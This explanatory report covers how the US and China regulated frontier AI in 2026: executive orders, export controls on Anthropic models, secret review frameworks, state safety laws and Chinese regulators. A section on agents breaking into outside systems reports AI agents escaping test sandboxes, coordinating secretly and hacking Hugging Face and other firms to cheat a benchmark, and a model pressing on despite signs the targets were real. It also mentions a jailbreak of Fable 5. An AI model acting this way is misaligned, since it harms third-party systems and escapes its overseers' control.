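# How the United States and China regulate AI and guard against its security risks

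## The events of 2026 and the bodies that act in each country

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), each regulate the technology at home and guard their networks, chips and models against the other. At the start of 2026, China already had binding rules for AI services open to the public, while the US federal government had almost none and the Trump administration did not want any. Over the year both governments tightened their control of AI, partly because they distrusted each other and partly because the newest systems proved able to break into computers on their own. In May, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed to reopen official talks on AI. However, keeping a capability from a rival may make that rival less willing to work on a danger both countries face.

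### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead among developers of these models. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, as frontier developers.

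Many frontier models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers reach them over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to American models, and officials in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had used distillation to make such progress. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recounts that dispute from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

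An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons without a licence. Because it covers persons, it can prevent a foreign engineer who works in California from receiving listed software or technology.

Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from Tsinghua, lists loss of control among the technical risks that both countries share and neither can handle alone.

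### Policy at the start of the year

Trump repealed President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as he had promised during his campaign. The repeal removed little, because the order had placed only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, by the Center for American Progress's count. Some states had gone further. California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

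In China, providers must register their algorithms or AI services with the regulator, often before launch, through a procedure called filing. They must also label AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, attributes stricter enforcement during the year to the labelling duty and new rules for particular sectors. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a 4 November report on plans for a general AI law, notes that China still has no unified national statute on AI.

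The two governments had hardly discussed AI with each other. Their officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. The governments held no further official talks on AI in the two years before the two countries' leaders met in Beijing in May 2026.

### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD,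 an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

This skill helps attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It shared the model with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach the same level soon, and some of those developers to be less careful.

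These were a developer's claims about its own product, but others could check them. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel patched the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many unpatched flaws, the company published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let outsiders confirm later that it already held the details. Use by other organisations then supported the claims. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and that about 150 more organisations would gain access.

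The announcement changed policy in Washington. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models before release. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists Mythos among the reasons for the order. Mythos Preview, the April model, is separate from Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to the general public in a version called Fable 5.

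### AI agents break into outside systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a long series of its own actions, such as running programs or opening web pages. Developers test how well their agents can hack, and they switch off many safeguards to measure the most the model can do. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, a set of computers with no path to the internet. In 2026 this isolation failed at four American companies.

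The most serious case was an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. On 16 July, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that autonomous agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets, and it did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. During an internal test of hacking skill, its models had gained access to the internet and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

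Later accounts differ on how many agents took part, which model drove them and who caught them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August after a longer investigation, settles most of these questions. There were many agents, although Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) describes only one. The agents shared discoveries through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's own systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Together, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one.

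OpenAI's first statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. But according to the August chronology, an alert reached that team on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and staff connected the two events on 20 July. One internal team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what that behaviour meant, and the tests resumed.

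Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain the incident. Hugging Face describes a narrower role, saying that its staff used the model, GLM-5.2, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They had first tried American commercial models, but those models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the attack data.

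As far as OpenAI could reconstruct, the agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed. They kept going because they had read a public description of the scoring that required more. OpenAI's own version did not, so they gained nothing from the break-in. For several days, people at OpenAI did not know what their own agents were doing, which comes close to the definition of loss of control. The episode ended when staff noticed and stopped the runs.

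OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error at Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the models connected. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

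In July Anthropic regarded these events as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by 9 September it had changed its mind. In August its staff had found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first review had missed. A much wider search later found no others of similar severity. Experiments on the Mythos 5 run had also weakened the earlier explanation. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica of the episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

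Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and Reuters attributed this to a configuration error as well. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during a test run by Irregular, though they reportedly took no information, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case with a different cause, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

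The public began to learn of these events in July, but the earliest known break-in happened in January, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The number of known cases therefore depends on how thoroughly each developer has searched its own logs and how willing it is to publish what it finds.

### Who acts in the United States

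No single American agency regulates AI. Executive Order 14409 makes three bodies jointly responsible for the classified testing of models. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the country's signals intelligence service and has a directorate for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects power grids, hospitals and other essential services against physical and digital attack. The Treasury Department has expertise in the security of the banking system.

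The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that these agencies can do the work. Under Trump, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and as of June it had not had a Senate-confirmed head since he took office. The order seems to rely on the Treasury to fill the gap, but the centre thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead work on AI risks across the government. The centre, a critic, made this judgement two weeks after the signing, before the tests could have begun.

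The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in the testing, but it has a stronger power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. On 12 June BIS directed Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, and the general public temporarily lost access to both models. The Defense Department has used its influence as a customer. In February it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, and the administration has continued to contest the case in court.

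Only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test or license models, and it has not done so. Members have introduced bills and written letters. One letter, from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), followed Meta's admission in August and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Caixin reported on 4 November that the Democrats had won back both chambers, so control of Congress is about to change. Until Congress acts, states such as California supply most of the binding safety law.

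### Who acts in China

More bodies share the work in China, but the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), clearly leads. It receives the filings and enforces the rules on content and labels. The CAC came to AI from supervising online speech, whereas the American testers came to it from defending networks. Mills, in a brief secondary account, reports that the CAC sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI over missing or faulty labels. In September the CAC published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which now also covers agents and open-source models.

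The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and speaks for the government on the direction of AI policy. In November, one of its officials promised faster work on a general AI law. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes the industry and sets its technical standards. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that in August the ministry's vice minister counted nearly 200 key AI standards and said several cities were trying out ethics reviews. The State Administration for Market Regulation promotes Chinese standards abroad. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides the 78 into 29 basic standards and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities. Both counts come from officials through state media and don't show how strict the standards are.

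The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees its ethics. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. Ministries often make rules together. For example, the science ministry, the police ministry, MIIT and the NDRC joined the CAC in issuing China's 2023 measures on generative AI. National statutes must be passed by the National People's Congress, the legislature, or its Standing Committee. During the legislature's annual session in 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, said that research into an AI law would speed up that year.

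### The main steps since April

The American policy entries for June to early August follow the Center for American Progress, and the Chinese entry for July follows Xiao.

| Date (2026) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public | – |
| May | Trump agrees in Beijing to official talks on AI | Xi agrees to the same talks |
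| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | – |
| 12 June | BIS applies export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | – |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request | – |
| July | Government clears GPT-5.6 for broad launch (reported 8 July) | Xi calls for AI "always under human control"; a new world AI cooperation body opens in Shanghai |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in; OpenAI admits that its models did it | – |
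| 30 July | Anthropic reports three break-ins | – |
| Early August | Government reportedly completes its testing framework and keeps it unpublished; Meta reports a break-in | – |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full findings | MIIT counts nearly 200 key AI standards |
| September | Anthropic reports a fourth break-in; Google confirms three | CAC publishes the third version of its safety framework |
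| September | Agrees with China on a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents | Agrees with the United States on the same line |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | NDRC promises faster work on a general AI law |
| 24 November | – | Market regulator counts 78 international AI standards under Chinese leadership |

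## How the US government reviews frontier models before release

The United States has a written, voluntary procedure for reviewing frontier models before release. In June 2026, before that procedure was ready, the government took stronger measures, using export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market and asking OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

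The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up a review of new models. The full text is in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The agencies must first build a classified benchmark to test models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. Before deciding, the director consults the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen.

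A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the company's secrets and limit what officials may do with the model. This period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a group that would include critical infrastructure companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The public release would come last, and the order sets no length for the time between the partner release and the public one.

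A May draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model, but Trump declined to sign it because he thought it too regulatory. The final order allows less time but otherwise hardly differs, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early. Anthropic had provided similar early access to Mythos Preview on its own in April. The government is also a customer for these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

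Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give the agencies, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

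The order does not specify what happens after a bad result, set a safety standard for models to meet, or provide a procedure for settling disagreements. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers don't take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of unreleased models could become targets.

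### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, one week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic writes that before the release it spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms. This testing took thousands of hours in total.

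The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and calls the facts murky. The administration may also have had a second worry, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic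 model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

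The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, unless they were lawful permanent residents, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

Commerce eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Semafor puts at more than 100 US institutions, and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, after 19 days.

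The return came with conditions, set out in a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

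By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

It is unclear how much danger the ban removed. Anthropic tested less capable models on the same flaws, and its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If those results are right, the ban denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence to the contrary.

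### The legal basis for the withdrawal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world. Rozenshtein writes that Lutnick's letter was also the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

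Lutnick cited two provisions, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds problems with how he used them. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, is a regulation on items that could serve military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to citizens of every other country as well, and Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence use he feared. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

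Even if both provisions apply, it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A model's weights, its trained parameters, are the clearest case of a technology that export law can control. But Anthropic's users never receive the weights; they send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* describes the problem as access crossing the border without the technology itself.

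For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. BIS has generally understood a release as a transfer that reveals the technology. In a 2016 rule, it excluded cases where someone could access the technology but had not. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

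The government could answer that access to a model amounts to release because a rival can recover much of the model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay replies that the deemed export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code that a programmer wrote. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

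Rozenshtein describes a more promising argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers could contain such information about tools for cyberattacks. That would support a control on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute. Congress also had doubts about the law's reach. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

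Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but whether it had the authority to impose them remained unresolved.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June, describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release.

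OpenAI complied the next day and opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies' participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. Government approval of each customer would be much closer to a licence than notification would.

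The company accepted the delay as the fastest route to a broad launch while the administration worked on its framework. But it wrote that a process like this should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend networks.

In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the most capable of the three versions, stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. But on one hacking benchmark, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output.

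On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, a phrase that the Center for American Progress treats as formal government approval. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Pre-release review would have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Under section 3, the government's access period comes before a planned release, so a developer has no reason to offer a model it intends to use only internally.

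### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

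The order does not require this much secrecy. It classifies the benchmark with good reason, since developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well on them. But it does not classify the framework, and a rule about which developers should come forward, and when, need not reveal any of the tests.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer may therefore have to guess whether its next model falls under the scheme. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published. Even at the large companies, according to the LessWrong post, most employees have no security clearance and so cannot read classified rules that govern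 their own work.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a writer and critic of the AI industry who received a copy, concluded that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No later developments were known as of early December.

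In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) identifies three questions the secrecy leaves open: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last could affect safety directly, because if the framework restricts such sharing, American developers could lose the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester.

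### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is the government's civilian testing centre for AI models. Agreements that predate the order gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not make the testing public.

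In the Fable dispute, CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce Department, which it is part of, had treated as inadequate in its order.

Yet CAISI cannot block a release, and section 3 does not mention it. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director, so civilian testers have an advisory role, but the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the central decision when it sets the threshold. CAISI may still become more important in practice, because Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

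The Super Intelligence Force is newer, and its role in model review is much less clear. Trump announced it on 4 October as an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The administration has used "super intelligence" for AI in general since September, so the name does not limit the task force to systems that exceed human ability. Section 3 gives the director no part in the review, although the director oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. A presidential task force can coordinate these agencies, but it could compel a company to act only through a power that the law already gives one of them.

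### The dispute over de facto licensing

Critics say the United States now has de facto licensing, in which developers need the government's consent to release a model even though no law requires it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, argues there that the government's steps together created such a system, though no single step did. After 12 June, every developer knew what the government could do to a company that turned down a request. Lutnick's own description fits this view. When Fable 5 returned, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

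There is less evidence of a lasting system than of what happened in June. Both restrictions were short and began before the framework existed, so they may have been stopgaps. The framework could show whether developers may now decline a review without consequences, which is one reason its secrecy badly weakens the government's case.

Conner objects that Congress never gave the president control over model releases. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order on related grounds four days before Lutnick's letter, arguing that it rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. The administration's best reply is that OpenAI agreed to a request, and that export law plausibly covers part of what Anthropic was offering. The export-law argument is reasonably strong for weights and dangerous answers,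 but weak for a ban on every foreign user.

The favouritism charge is mostly hypothetical. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or clearing a model from a company the president's family had invested in while holding back a competitor's. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

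Other evidence also supports the charge of retaliation. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The request to OpenAI soon afterwards weakens the idea that only Anthropic faced restrictions, although Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was about security or politics.

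Defenders of the administration emphasise the danger the models pose, and Mythos Preview's record of finding flaws supports their concern. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Even a sceptical Lawfare article acknowledges that a hostile actor could gain real advantages against financial and infrastructure systems if such a model's guardrails failed, and that export controls could be justifiable.

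They can also argue that the government had few alternatives. Congress has not given it the power to suspend a dangerous model, and a new regulation with public notice and comment takes far longer than a letter. Lutnick's letter had its effect within hours. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, defended the department's speed in settling the matter with Anthropic two weeks later.

The need to act quickly is a good defence of the government's conduct in the first few days, but it does not explain why the government kept its reasons private afterwards. Just Security's article suggests that it could have published the nature of the threat, the steps that would end it, and whether other models with similar weaknesses would face the same treatment. The restriction was also poorly targeted. Because it sorted users by nationality, it cut off American defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix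 flaws, along with ordinary customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

Many people who disagree about the order agree that Congress should legislate. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order is well structured but should have been mandatory. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which opposes approving models the way the government approves drugs, also calls for a statute, with clear standards and civilian authorities in charge. It also suggests that Anthropic may see the episode as a partial win, because the company has wanted pre-release licensing all along. Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario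 Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Bills in Congress include parts of these ideas.

Any such law would need a standard for when a flaw is serious enough to justify action, and in June there was none. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. By Sacks's account, it would score much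 higher. The companies writing the standard are ones whose models the government might block, so a regulator would still need its own testers to decide which account was right.

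## US state safety laws and the bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither California's nor New York's law lets a regulator block a model because it is dangerous.

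California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, a way to shut a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had neither requirement. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. This account comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

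### Who must comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

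The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions. In both states, most duties fall on large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but neither act sets a fine for those that don't.

New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Neither act is limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer with enough revenue and a model running in New York would have to file the same reports, although the state might struggle to collect a fine.

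### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Both acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

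The framework has to cover ten subjects. The developer must explain how it:

- follows national and international standards
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them
- chooses safeguards based on the results
- reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- keeps the framework up to date
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
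- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure its own staff follow these processes
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

Neither state sets the thresholds itself or requires a minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak framework could still comply. But a company must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined if it doesn't. It must also review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

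Each new model also needs a transparency report, in which a large developer summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is not a legal finding.

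SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns about catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report them internally. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

### Which incidents developers must report

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

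- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

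In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

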